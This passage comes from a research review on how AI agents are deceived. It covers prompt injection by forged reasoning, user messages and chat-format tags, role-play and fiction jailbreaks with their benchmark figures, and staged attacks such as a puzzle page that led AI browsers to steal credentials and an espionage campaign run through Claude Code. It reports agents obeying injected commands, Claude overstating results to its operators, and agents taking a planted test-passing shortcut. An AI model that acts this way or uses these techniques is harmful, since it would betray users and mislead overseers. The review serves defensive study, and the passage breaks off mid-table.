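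Ye and colleagues removed this overlap by taking 250 passages of ordinary web text and making five copies of each. They wrapped the copies in each model's system, user, chain-of-thought, assistant and tool tags, with one type of tag per copy. Because the words are identical in all five, the probe can separate the roles only by the change each tag causes in the hidden states of the words that follow. The researchers excluded the tags' own tokens and added filler text so that a passage's position would not reveal its role.

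For a token *t* with hidden state *h*ₜ, the probe assigns a probability to each role *r*:

P(r | hₜ) = exp(wᵣ · hₜ + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · hₜ + bₛ)

The weights wᵣ and bᵣ come from training, and the sum runs over all the roles. The CoTness of a token is the probability that the probe gives to the chain-of-thought role, CoTness(t) = P(CoT | hₜ). Userness, Toolness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the user, tool and system roles.

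The first trial used a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b. Although the probe had not been trained on conversations, it gave the model's reasoning an average CoTness of 85% and the rest of the text 5% or less. The researchers then deleted all the tags, and the reasoning still scored 83%. Finally, they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, as if the user had typed all of it, and the reasoning scored 85% for CoTness and 2% for Userness.

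They repeated the test on four open-weight models with 200 conversations, this time putting real users' messages inside tool tags, where an injected command would appear. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, compared with 84% to almost 100% under the correct tags, and Toolness never exceeded 20%. If tags alone determined Userness, it would have dropped to about zero.

A classifier that could only learn the effect of tags therefore responds to style, even when the tag and the style conflict. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models represent "tagged as the user" and "sounds like the user" as the same thing. In a footnote, they say more cautiously that the two are overlapping projections of the hidden state. The caution is justified because a model could also represent the tag separately, in a form that this classifier misses.

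### Confusion and compliance

If role confusion causes these attacks to succeed, the more confused a model is, the more often it should comply. The forged passages had a higher average CoTness than gpt-oss-20b's genuine reasoning, 79% against 68%. Ye and colleagues then removed features of the style one at a time, and CoTness and success fell together:

| Change to the forged passage | CoTness | Attack success |
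|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Different pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five characteristic phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences turned into standard prose | 42% | 26% |
| Complete rewording | 20% | 10% |

Across 626 attempts with original and reworded passages, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest.

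Users have no single style, so to test commands that pass as the user's, the researchers varied the wrapper around one fixed command to upload a secret file. They wrote 212 wrappers. Some labelled the text in plain words as coming from the user or from a tool, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and some did not indicate a source. The researchers then ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, each with a randomly chosen wrapper and web page, and measured the Userness of the command alone. Success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

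Wrappers that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. To check whether these were better attacks for some unrelated reason, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the declared role. Userness, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a coefficient of 6.01 with a standard error of 1.30. Among wrappers that declared the same role, an increase of 0.1 multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

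A plain statement of who is speaking can work like a tag, and tags themselves began as plain text. Early users of language models got answers by typing speakers' names into the text, as in a play script, and developers only later turned these labels into formal tags. In a summary quoted on Schneier on Security, the researchers call the tags "a formatting trick that became the security architecture" of modern models.

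Text can pass for the system prompt because of where it appears. Ye and colleagues inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens into a scrambled conversation. The prompt's Systemness was about 5%, while untagged chatter at the very beginning scored close to 100%. This may be specific to one family of models. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested conflicting instructions in 14 open-weight models. When it acted, gpt-oss followed a policy placed first, in the system message, in most conflicts, but every Qwen model followed later text in most of them.

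### Imitated chat formats

An attacker can also forge the tags themselves. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) wrote tool results that imitated the target model's chat format, so that part of the text looked like a system message and part like a new user request. The rise in attack success mentioned earlier, from about 5% to 32%, is an average over six open-weight models on the AgentDojo benchmark. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of simpler tasks, the average rose from 15% to 46%.

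The format also lets an attacker who can send only one message forge a discussion that the agent appears to have already had. Chang and colleagues had a model write seven-turn conversations in which the user gradually explained why the malicious step was necessary and the assistant agreed to take it. Across both benchmarks, these conversations succeeded 13.8% of the time when written as plain text in a tool result and 45.6% of the time when written in the target's chat format.

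Attacks that used a format borrowed from another model worked more often the more that format resembled the target's own. On InjecAgent, Llama 4 followed 50% of plain injections but only 14% to 41% of those in another model's format. Still, borrowed formats often worked on closed models whose real formats are secret. For example, using OpenAI's gpt-oss format raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6% to 40%.

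These experiments changed the appearance of the text and the tokens the model received at the same time. The two can vary separately. The software that prepares the text may turn a marker's characters into a single reserved token, which appeared in training only at real boundaries between messages, or into a series of ordinary tokens that spell out the same characters. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) kept the characters identical and varied only the tokens.

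On three of four model families, removing the reserved tokens lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points. Llama 3.1, for example, followed 98% of injections with reserved markers, 40% with look-alikes and 52% with roles labelled in plain words. On Qwen3-8B the difference was at most 8 points. That model apparently used its written reasoning to interpret the look-alike markers as the start of a new message, since the look-alikes' success rate fell from 75% to 36% when Zhan and colleagues suppressed that reasoning.

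This complicates but does not refute the claim that style overrides tags. When Ye and colleagues gave text a genuine tag that conflicted with its style, models followed the style. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, the marker and the message agreed, and a genuine marker gave the message much more authority. They also found that much software lets outsiders insert real markers. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the Hugging Face platform, 33 of 67 distinct configurations leave the tokens that mark tool calls and tool results outside the standard protection. Protecting these tokens may not be enough, since an attacker who searched for substitutes among ordinary tokens regained most of the lost success.

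### Newer and larger models

Ye and colleagues tested only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and ran all 1,000 attempts with varied wrappers on the smallest. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. They built everyday tasks in which the attacker's request looked as innocent as the user's, so a model could resist only by identifying who had made it. A forged user message, with imitated markers and a plausible request, succeeded at least 98% of the time on five of the six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, and 72.5% of the time on the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

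An experiment on AgentDojo, where some of the attacker's tasks are obviously malicious, compared forged requests with the same requests from the real user. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the requests when the user made them and 47.8% when the attacker forged them. For Claude Opus 5 the figures were 28.6% and 29.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed the forged requests about two-thirds as often as the real ones.

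The attacker in these tests could insert any characters into a tool result, which some software would not allow. With the benchmark's usual formatting, which neutralises certain characters, Opus 5 resisted the attack and GPT-5.4 did not. In another common format, with line breaks and quotation marks neutralised, Opus 5 obeyed the forgery 84% as often as it obeyed the user. The tests did not include the newer models that have since come out.

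Edelman and colleagues agree that models misjudge who is speaking, but they dispute that style alone is responsible. They asked models whether a snippet had come from a tool, using either wording typical of another role or forged markers around neutral text. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never misled by wording but failed on forged markers, while GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to wording. The exact scores depended on how the researchers phrased the question, so the contrast may be less sharp than it looks. Ye and colleagues also allowed for cues other than style, including position and plain declarations, but their main claim that style dominates does not hold for every model.

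Why don't models simply learn the right rule, which is easy to state? Edelman and colleagues compared three rules that a model might use:

| How the model identifies the speaker | Misleading wording | Forged markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the wording | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| By anything that resembles a marker | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| By genuine markers only | Correct | Correct | Correct |

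They showed mathematically that a tiny two-layer model can implement any of these rules. In the wording rule, each token x adds log(D_u(x) / D_t(x)) to a score, where D_u and D_t are the token's frequencies in user and tool messages. A positive total means "user". In the marker rules, a number η between 0 and 1 sets how much a forged marker counts as a real one. If the training data contain no forged markers, η has no effect on the model's calculations during training, so ordinary training does not push it to zero. The fault appears only when an attacker forges a marker.

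The same reasoning explains why training against known attacks can leave others open. Edelman and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-27B, which misleading wording and forged markers both fooled every time. After training against misleading wording, the model identified the source correctly in every new attack of that kind but in none that used forged markers in Qwen's own format. Training against forged markers produced the reverse pattern. Each time, the model learned a rule that went beyond its training examples, so "memorisation" is a little too narrow a word, but it still did not learn to track the source.

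Ye and colleagues point out another drawback of this kind of training. A model that learns to treat reasoning-like text as suspect, but cannot identify its source, must also treat its own reasoning as suspect. It would then be less likely to act on its conclusions, and its written reasoning would be a poorer guide to what it does next.

### Does confusion cause obedience?

The evidence linking role confusion to success is partly experimental, because Ye and colleagues changed the text and observed the effect. However, they did not change the hidden state directly. A wrapper that raises Userness could make a model comply by some other route, in which case Userness would accompany compliance without causing it. Settling this would require changing the internal signal directly while keeping the text the same.

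*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) did this on small models. It defined role slightly differently, as whether the user's message presented a command as something to do or as material to process, such as a note to summarise. A probe on Qwen-2.5-7B distinguished the two with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance, even after the researchers reversed the relation between role and quotation marks. So this model did represent whether the user had authorised a command, and superficial features could not explain the result.

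Yu and colleagues then changed the part of the hidden state that lay along this role direction. In the model's later layers, this switched its choice between two tools in 82% to 98% of cases. It never did so in earlier layers, where a probe could already read the role. In a separate set of attacks, pushing the state away from "instruction" lowered the attacks' success rate from 46% to 26% without harming the user's own tasks. These results are evidence that such a signal can influence behaviour. The early-layer result also shows that a probe's accuracy at some layer doesn't prove that the model uses the information there, which is a reason for caution about the middle-layer results of Ye and colleagues.

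Other internal signals may be closer to the cause. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted role probes to two newer open-weight models and measured the Systemness of injected prompts. As role confusion predicts, Systemness separated successful attacks from harmless text better than it separated failed attacks from harmless text, with scores of 0.82 against 0.63 on one model and 0.80 against 0.76 on the other. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved away from the user's task separated successful attacks better than Systemness did, scoring 0.95 and 0.89.

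Some models also obey the wrong party without any sign of confusion. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on 634 steps in which Qwen3-8B met an injection and a probe detected the exposure. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that when the system prompt and the user conflicted, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt only 10% of the time, although its hidden states contained a readable signal about how to resolve the conflict. Improving models' ability to distinguish sources would not by itself fix such failures.

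### Is "deceived" the right word?

In an everyday lie, the listener considers a claim and accepts it. If Ye and colleagues are right, a model that mistakes a web page's text for the user's does so without evaluating any claim. The false source is already part of the representation that determines the model's action, and the model represents the injected request much like any other request from the user.

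The traveller on the platform is in a similar position, however. She saw a fight and decided how to respond, without anyone telling her that the two men were fighting. Goffman described fabrication as an effort to manage activity, which need not involve a false statement. An agent can therefore be a contained party without having weighed and believed anything.

A more important difference is that the agent could see where the text really came from. The thieves on the platform gave the traveller no sign that they were performing, but the attacker has to leave in place the genuine tag that marks the text as tool output. The agent is like a bank clerk who pays out on a letter written in the manager's style, even though the envelope bears a stranger's address. We might call the clerk careless, but we would still say the letter deceived him.

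"Deception" describes forged reasoning less well. A swindler can supply false evidence, but the victim draws the conclusion herself, and a silly enough argument will make her suspicious. The forged passage presents the conclusion as one the model has already drawn, which would explain why an argument from the colour of a shirt worked almost as well as a plausible one. "Impersonation" is a more exact term for what the attacker does here, and "misattribution" for what happens in the model.

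Under the weaker definition of deception introduced earlier, the victim only has to register something untrue and act on it. This covers both the forged message and the forged reasoning, and role probes offer some evidence that "register" refers to a real state of the model. The definition does not cover the cases in which Qwen3-8B recognised an attack and went along with it, because nothing misled the model about the source. Qwen3-8B came closest to being deceived in the ordinary sense when it inferred from look-alike markers that someone new was speaking.

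Asking a model who is speaking does not reliably show which of these has happened. Edelman and colleagues asked two open-weight models whether the user had sent a quoted passage, and at first the models misattributed exactly those passages that had fooled them. When the researchers added an instruction to the injected text about how to answer such questions, Gemma 4 31B named the tool as the source almost every time and Qwen3.5-27B did so three times in four, yet the injections still worked. In every one of these tool results, their improved role probe, trained on conversations made of random tokens, still found text that the model did not represent as coming from a tool.

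## Role-play and fiction used to obtain what a model would refuse

Keying changes what the participants would say is going on, but it does not make a text any less usable. The brothers on the platform go home unhurt because they pulled their punches, but if a character in a novel correctly explains how to make a poison, the reader has a working recipe. A model can therefore do harm by writing fiction even when nobody has misled it, and people who expect it to refuse a direct request have a reason to ask for a story.

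*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) captures this difference by giving most responses two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the response treats the hazardous behaviour as acceptable, and a neutral narrative scores 1. "Enablement" measures whether the response materially helps the user carry out the behaviour. A score of 2 on either makes the response a violation. A story that describes a murder neutrally can pass, but a story with usable instructions fails even if the narrator condemns them.

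Some text is harmful even though it contains no instructions. Someone could take a hateful speech written for a fictional demagogue and deliver it unchanged to a real audience. The benchmark can count such complete, reusable text as enablement, and it has no narrative exemption for child sexual exploitation.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that jailbreaks do not generally make a model's answers worse. If they did, the harm would be smaller. However, 19 of the paper's 28 jailbreaks relied on ciphers and only some of the other nine on role-play, so it is weaker evidence about role-play than about jailbreaks in general.

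### Who is deceived

A novelist might ask a model for a scene in which a pharmacist poisons her husband. She wants the scene, the model writes it, and the company that runs the writing tool expects such requests, so nobody is contained. If the scene includes a real poison and a lethal dose, it is a keying with real effects, like the story in which the assistant sent a real email.

Someone else might send the same request to learn the dose, which would make the story a fabricated keying. The operator is contained because it thinks it is helping an author. The model is contained in the weaker sense discussed earlier, since it identifies the request as a writing task and responds accordingly.

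An assigned persona need not involve a false belief. The user tells the model to play a character who follows different rules, often one with no rules, and may be open about wanting forbidden answers. But the user has no authority to cancel the developer's rules, which still apply to the model in its part, just as the law still applies to an actor who commits a crime on stage while playing a man above the law. The operator is contained if it believes its assistant is still following its instructions. Perhaps nobody is contained if a games company has assigned the persona itself, for instance to voice a villain.

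Attackers can also combine these devices. One well-known template asks the model to play a historical figure who has invented an amoral chatbot, and to give the chatbot's answers. This puts two layers of pretence around the answers without changing their content.

### A chat model as a character

Persona prompts may work because a chat model is already playing a part. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge range of texts, so it can continue the speech of many characters. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues argued that role-play is a useful way to understand what such models do. On this view, later training teaches the model to play one character, a helpful and harmless assistant.

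Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character inside three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They compiled 275 roles, from editors and jesters to ghosts, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded the answers that did not express the role and averaged the model's hidden states over the rest. The result was a list of numbers for each role, called a role vector.

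They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The main direction was very similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans towards the other. The models' ordinary answers lay about 3% of the way along the range from the consultants' end.

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as a difference between two averages:

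v = (mean hidden state of ordinary answers) − (mean vector of the roles the model fully adopted)

To test whether this direction affects behaviour, they added multiples of v to the hidden states as the models wrote. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim to be somebody else. Qwen, when assigned the role of an economist and asked where it came from, normally named the laboratory that developed it, but after the push it said it was born in São Paulo.

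The researchers also combined personas with harmful questions to make 1,100 jailbreak prompts. The models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of these, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions without a persona. Pushing the models towards the assistant end of the axis reduced the harmful answers considerably. In most cases the models steered the answer towards something harmless instead of refusing.

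### What moves a model along the axis

A model can also drift from its assistant persona when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed within the assistant's usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the models about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

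The researchers call this movement "drift", but the user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), so the distance did not mainly build up over successive turns. The same message predicted the change since the previous answer poorly (R² of 0.10). In another conversation, Qwen played a broker who dealt in inside information. After a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the assistant's range, it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

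A character can be far from the assistant without being dangerous. Across 2,750 opening exchanges in different roles, distance correlated only moderately with harmful answers to the next question (r between 0.39 and 0.52). Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

The effect of a persona also depends on the attack used with it. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested a conscientious persona on Llama-2-7B, a much older model. The persona raised the success rate of one attack by 56 percentage points and of another by 4, but it did not raise that of a third.

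None of this shows that a persona prompt deceives the model. The axis measures how closely a model's internal state resembles its state as an assistant, and sincere requests can change that too. Requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant state, so a monitor that flagged every such shift would also flag sincere requests for help with writing.

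### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues developed a method called activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the assistant end. At selected layers, it changes the hidden state h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, with v scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in a large collection of ordinary and role-played answers, which was close to the assistant's average position.

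On Qwen and Llama, the best capping settings cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role of the crooked broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. This was the closest any model in these experiments came to playing a harmful role without giving harmful answers.

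However, roughly two in five of the harmful answers remained. None of the four ability tests measured creative writing, so they would have missed it if the method made the models worse at voicing a convincing villain. Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models and turned off Qwen's written reasoning. Activation capping also requires access to a model's internals, which a business that rents a closed model does not have.

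### Do different jailbreaks share an internal effect?

If every jailbreak changed the same thing inside a model, defenders could concentrate on that change and pay less attention to the stories. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested whether jailbreaks share such a change, using four open models and 25 types of jailbreak, including personas, poems, odd formatting rules and strings of apparent gibberish. For each effective type, they averaged the change it made to the hidden state at the end of a request. They then subtracted this average, the jailbreak vector, while the model answered requests that used other types of jailbreak.

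Vectors derived from one type of jailbreak also worked against other types. On examples that had all succeeded before, subtracting any one vector reduced the average success rate to below 14%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left it between 57% and 71%. Adding a jailbreak vector to a plain harmful request often made the model comply.

The gibberish strings contain no story, role or game, yet their vector also stopped persona jailbreaks. Whatever the two kinds of jailbreak have in common therefore cannot be specific to pretence.

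Ball and colleagues also examined whether jailbreaks weaken a model's recognition of harm. They derived a direction that represents harmfulness by comparing hidden states for harmful questions with those for harmless rewrites. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks made requests look less harmful by this measure, but the size of the drop did not match the success rate. Poems produced one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B, while a prompt that cast Qwen 14B as an evil confidant succeeded 97% of the time with a smaller drop.

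Ball and colleagues found a shared component and a common tendency among successful jailbreaks. Sprocket Security overstates this work by citing it as showing that successful jailbreaks converge on one mechanism, the suppression of perceived harm. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes detect the harm but still fail to refuse, for instance because its training to follow instructions takes priority. A story could work in either way, by making a request seem harmless or by making harmful content seem permissible in fiction. The study's evidence on harmfulness is correlational, and all four models it tested are now old.

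### Which forms still work

The famous fixed templates have largely stopped working on the best-defended models. In the tests by Ball and colleagues, the template about the historical figure and his chatbot succeeded 68% to 98% of the time. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried six fixed disguises on two of Anthropic's models. They included a role-play in the style of "DAN", a once-popular persona with no restrictions, as well as ciphers and a request for an encyclopaedia article. An outside panel of five models judged the apparent successes, and an attack counted only if at least four found the response harmful.

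| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises, combined | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, no retries | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewording guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Franco gives no separate success rate for role-play. Each of the six disguises was used in 7,826 requests, and together they succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8, so even if every success came from role-play, it worked only about 1% of the time.

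Persuasive rewording mixes role-play with hypothetical cases and appeals to authority, so its figures don't measure the effect of fiction alone either. The higher rate for Fable 5.1 is partly uncertain because a newer model wrote the attacks against it. Franco reports that Fable 5.1 complied most often when requests had a plausible professional setting, such as a researcher studying coercion or a novelist writing a violent scene. In a small sample of its harmful responses, about a fifth opened with a refusal or an educational preface but then supplied the requested content, so a model can apparently reject a frame and still fulfil the request.

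Purpose-written stories worked much better against models from 2025. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, embedded harmful procedures in 40 cyberpunk stories and asked 26 models to analyse the plots using a scholarly scheme for folktales. The models gave unsafe answers 71.3% of the time on average, ranging from 47.5% for Anthropic's models to about 91% for Qwen's and Meta's. Since the stories already contained elements of the procedures, these rates do not show how much the models added. The models that refused rarely identified the harmful passage, which suggests that they were reacting to the general look of the task.

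The quality of the story seems to matter. In *Jailbreak Mimicry*, Ntais (2025) trained a small model on 529 successful reframings, including film scenes and game designs, and had it rewrite 200 new requests. GPT-OSS-20B answered 1.5% of the plain requests harmfully and 81% of the rewritten ones. Rewrites by a model without that training succeeded 12% of the time. Ntais had tested the training examples against GPT-OSS-20B, which probably raised the success rate on that model. The same rewrites succeeded 33% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

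Maple and colleagues make a broader comparison, testing eleven attacks on eight open-weight models. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. Role-play and templates formed one of the two most effective categories, though the benchmark gives no separate figure for that category. Three large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. This may be because they are robust, because they failed to understand the disguised requests, or because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak.

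### Should a fictional frame count?

Sprocket Security distinguishes two kinds of refusal. In "distributional safety", a model refuses because of how a request is framed, so reframing it can change the answer. In "semantic safety", it refuses because of what the person is asking for. The firm reports that the better models increasingly resist a bare claim to be a security auditor but still comply when several frames are combined. Bisconti and colleagues want research into whether models can learn to recognise harmful intent whatever form it takes. They argue that there is probably no end to the possible stories, so a defence that memorises suspicious ones will always miss new ones.

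However, many people have honest reasons for their frames. A teacher may need a sample phishing email for a class, and a security team may need working attack code to test its own systems. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a study of 32 frontier models in which those with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests (rank correlation 0.89). The paper adds that judging a request by its content can also go wrong, because a request to get around a rule may be reasonable if the rule is unjust or absurd.

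Franco's results show how refusals can complicate a safety score. Under an attack that repeatedly reworded requests, Fable 5 looked considerably safer than Opus 4.8, but it also returned an empty response much more often. Among the attempts each model answered, the attack succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. An empty response does prevent harm, but a model that rejected every fictional or professional setting would be of little use to novelists and security teams.

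The two sides disagree less about fiction than they seem to. A novelist needs the poisoning to be convincing but seldom needs the exact dose. A model could use the frame to decide what it may depict and the content to decide whether to give working instructions. This is roughly how the benchmark's two scores operate, and it would protect most fiction while withholding those instructions from people who use fiction as a pretext.

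The compromise fails for the security team because they need working code. An honest tester and a thief want the same code, so the model could not tell which of them is asking by separating the request's goal from its framing.

### What developers say about fiction and role-play

OpenAI's Model Spec handles much of the problem by type of content. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the rules in the February 2025 version. The spec prohibits sexual content involving minors, and the model may not even transform such material when a user supplies it. The spec restricts information hazards and sensitive personal data, but the model may transform text that already contains them, for example by translating it. Whether the model may produce sensitive content such as gore depends on context, which can include creative work.

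The folktale attack requests a plot analysis, which the rule allowing a model to transform a user's text permits up to a point, since the user supplied the story. The danger begins when the model fills in steps that the story left out.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, concede that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate, but argue that rules often fail to anticipate situations. They reserve firm rules mainly for when errors would have severe consequences, judgement may not be robust enough, or the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. A few hard constraints apply in every situation, so a fictional frame cannot lift them. Elsewhere the model has to weigh the request, and the constitution warns that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'".

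The constitution also addresses the risk that a model will lose its identity while playing a character. It compares the model to people, who can imagine being someone else without losing their sense of who they are, and expresses the hope that the model will keep returning to its identity as Claude. Lu and colleagues concluded that training ties models only loosely to the assistant character, but none of the three models they tested was Claude.

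## Games, tests and false histories staged for a working agent

A story about a burglary does no harm unless a reader acts on it, but an agent with access to its owner's accounts can take harmful actions itself while believing it is following the rules of a game. Attackers have staged puzzles and security tests to induce such actions. They can also lead an agent towards a harmful act over several exchanges, or plant a false record for it to find long afterwards.

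### A puzzle that ended in a theft

In June 2026 the security firm LayerX described an attack it calls BioShocking, after a video game whose hero accepts a false reality and obeys anyone who uses a certain phrase. The attack targeted AI browsers, which can click and type on a user's behalf and, as The Hacker News (2026) points out, can reach sites where the user is already signed in. LayerX tested six products: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome.

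The attack begins when a user opens a web page containing a puzzle and asks the agent to solve it. The puzzle is a simple sum, and the agent tries ordinary arithmetic before learning from the page's response that only a wrong answer scores. The page then instructs it to go to another address and copy the contents of a text box there. The address looks like part of the game but redirects to the user's work repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The agent copies login credentials from the repository, passes them to the attacker, answers a last question and celebrates winning the game.

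All six products did this, and none flagged the theft as a breach of its rules. LayerX had put the credentials in a harmless test file. In a real attack, the same redirect could lead to any site the user was logged in to.

LayerX had reported the flaw privately months earlier. It wrote to Perplexity, which makes Comet, on 20 October 2025, to OpenAI and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma on 30 October, and to Anthropic on 26 January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, the three smaller companies did not respond, and Anthropic's patch failed. Mascellino (2026) repeats this account in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* and mentions that his magazine had contacted the companies, but includes no replies.

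Parts of the game were honest, which becomes clear when we take its layers one at a time:

| Layer | Kind | Who knew of it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions is a puzzle to win | Keying | The attacker, the user and the agent |
| Wrong sums count as right | Keying | The attacker and the agent, and the user if she was watching |
| The user's work repository appears as the next stage of the puzzle | Fabrication | The attacker, though the agent could have noticed on arrival |
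| The puzzle exists to collect credentials | Fabrication | The attacker alone |

This user had asked for the game, whereas the email assistant described earlier joined one on a web page without its owner's knowledge. Ignoring any game that a web page declares would therefore not have been enough to protect this user. But she had authorised only a puzzle, and the redirect sent the agent to her employer's repository. In Goffman's terms, it took the agent past the game's external bracket without any signal that play had stopped.

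LayerX believes the false arithmetic detached the agents from reality, so they behaved as though their actions had no real consequences. A simpler explanation is that the agents were trying to win the puzzle, and copying the text was the next step. The demonstration does not show which explanation is right, because LayerX reports no comparison with a page that gave the same instructions without the false sums. LayerX also does not report how often it ran the attack on each product.

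### A security test that nobody had commissioned

Many security firms need an agent that can break into computers. In a penetration test, professionals use an intruder's methods against an organisation and then report the weaknesses they find. The test is a keying of a real attack because the organisation has agreed to it.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered a group that claimed to be doing such tests but had no agreement with its targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

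The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and persuaded Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and divided them among several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the copies could not see the wider plan.

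Claude mapped networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials on other systems and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at peak times performing several operations per second. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main escalations. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude also misled the operators by claiming to have credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so they had to check what it told them.

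The false test deceived Claude and, for a time, Anthropic. The target organisations never heard the story, although asking any one of them would have exposed it. The operators' sustained activity eventually gave them away by triggering Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned the accounts and notified those affected. An honest tester might have made any one of the requests. Their accumulation was suspicious, but a copy of Claude working on one small job could not see it.

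Anthropic calls role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. But its evidence does not separate the effect of the cover story from the effect of splitting the work into separate jobs. If each job looked routine, Claude might have done many of them without a cover story.

Anthropic writes in a later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that the campaign's method of automating attacks has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This statement does not cover the claim to be testing security. The attackers in these cyber operations used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found none who had used its Fable or Mythos models.

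### Which sentences change an agent's task

BioShocking and the espionage campaign each combined several devices, so we can't tell from either which device mattered. In *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, Mouzouni (2026) varied one sentence at a time over roughly 10,000 trials. Each agent could read and write files and run commands on a disposable, isolated system. The user asked it to write a short function that passed five tests. Mouzouni had planted a shortcut, a hidden file that made the test program report a perfect score whatever the function did.

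Every system prompt told the agent to respect all rules and access policies. One other sentence varied, in 37 versions, and most combinations of sentence and model had 50 trials. Five models faced all 37 versions, and two newer ones faced eight. The table gives the share of trials in which four of the models went for the shortcut:

| Sentence in the system prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
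|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary role only | 0–2% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0% |
| A puzzle that may contain hidden clues | 38–40% | 20% | 8–10% | 0% |
| A security contest to find a hidden "flag" | 32–34% | 8–10% | 10–14% | 14% |
| A software project that may contain hidden jokes | 22% | 10–12% | 4–6% | 4% |
| An instruction to check for hidden files | 18% | 13% | 6–12% | 4–10% |
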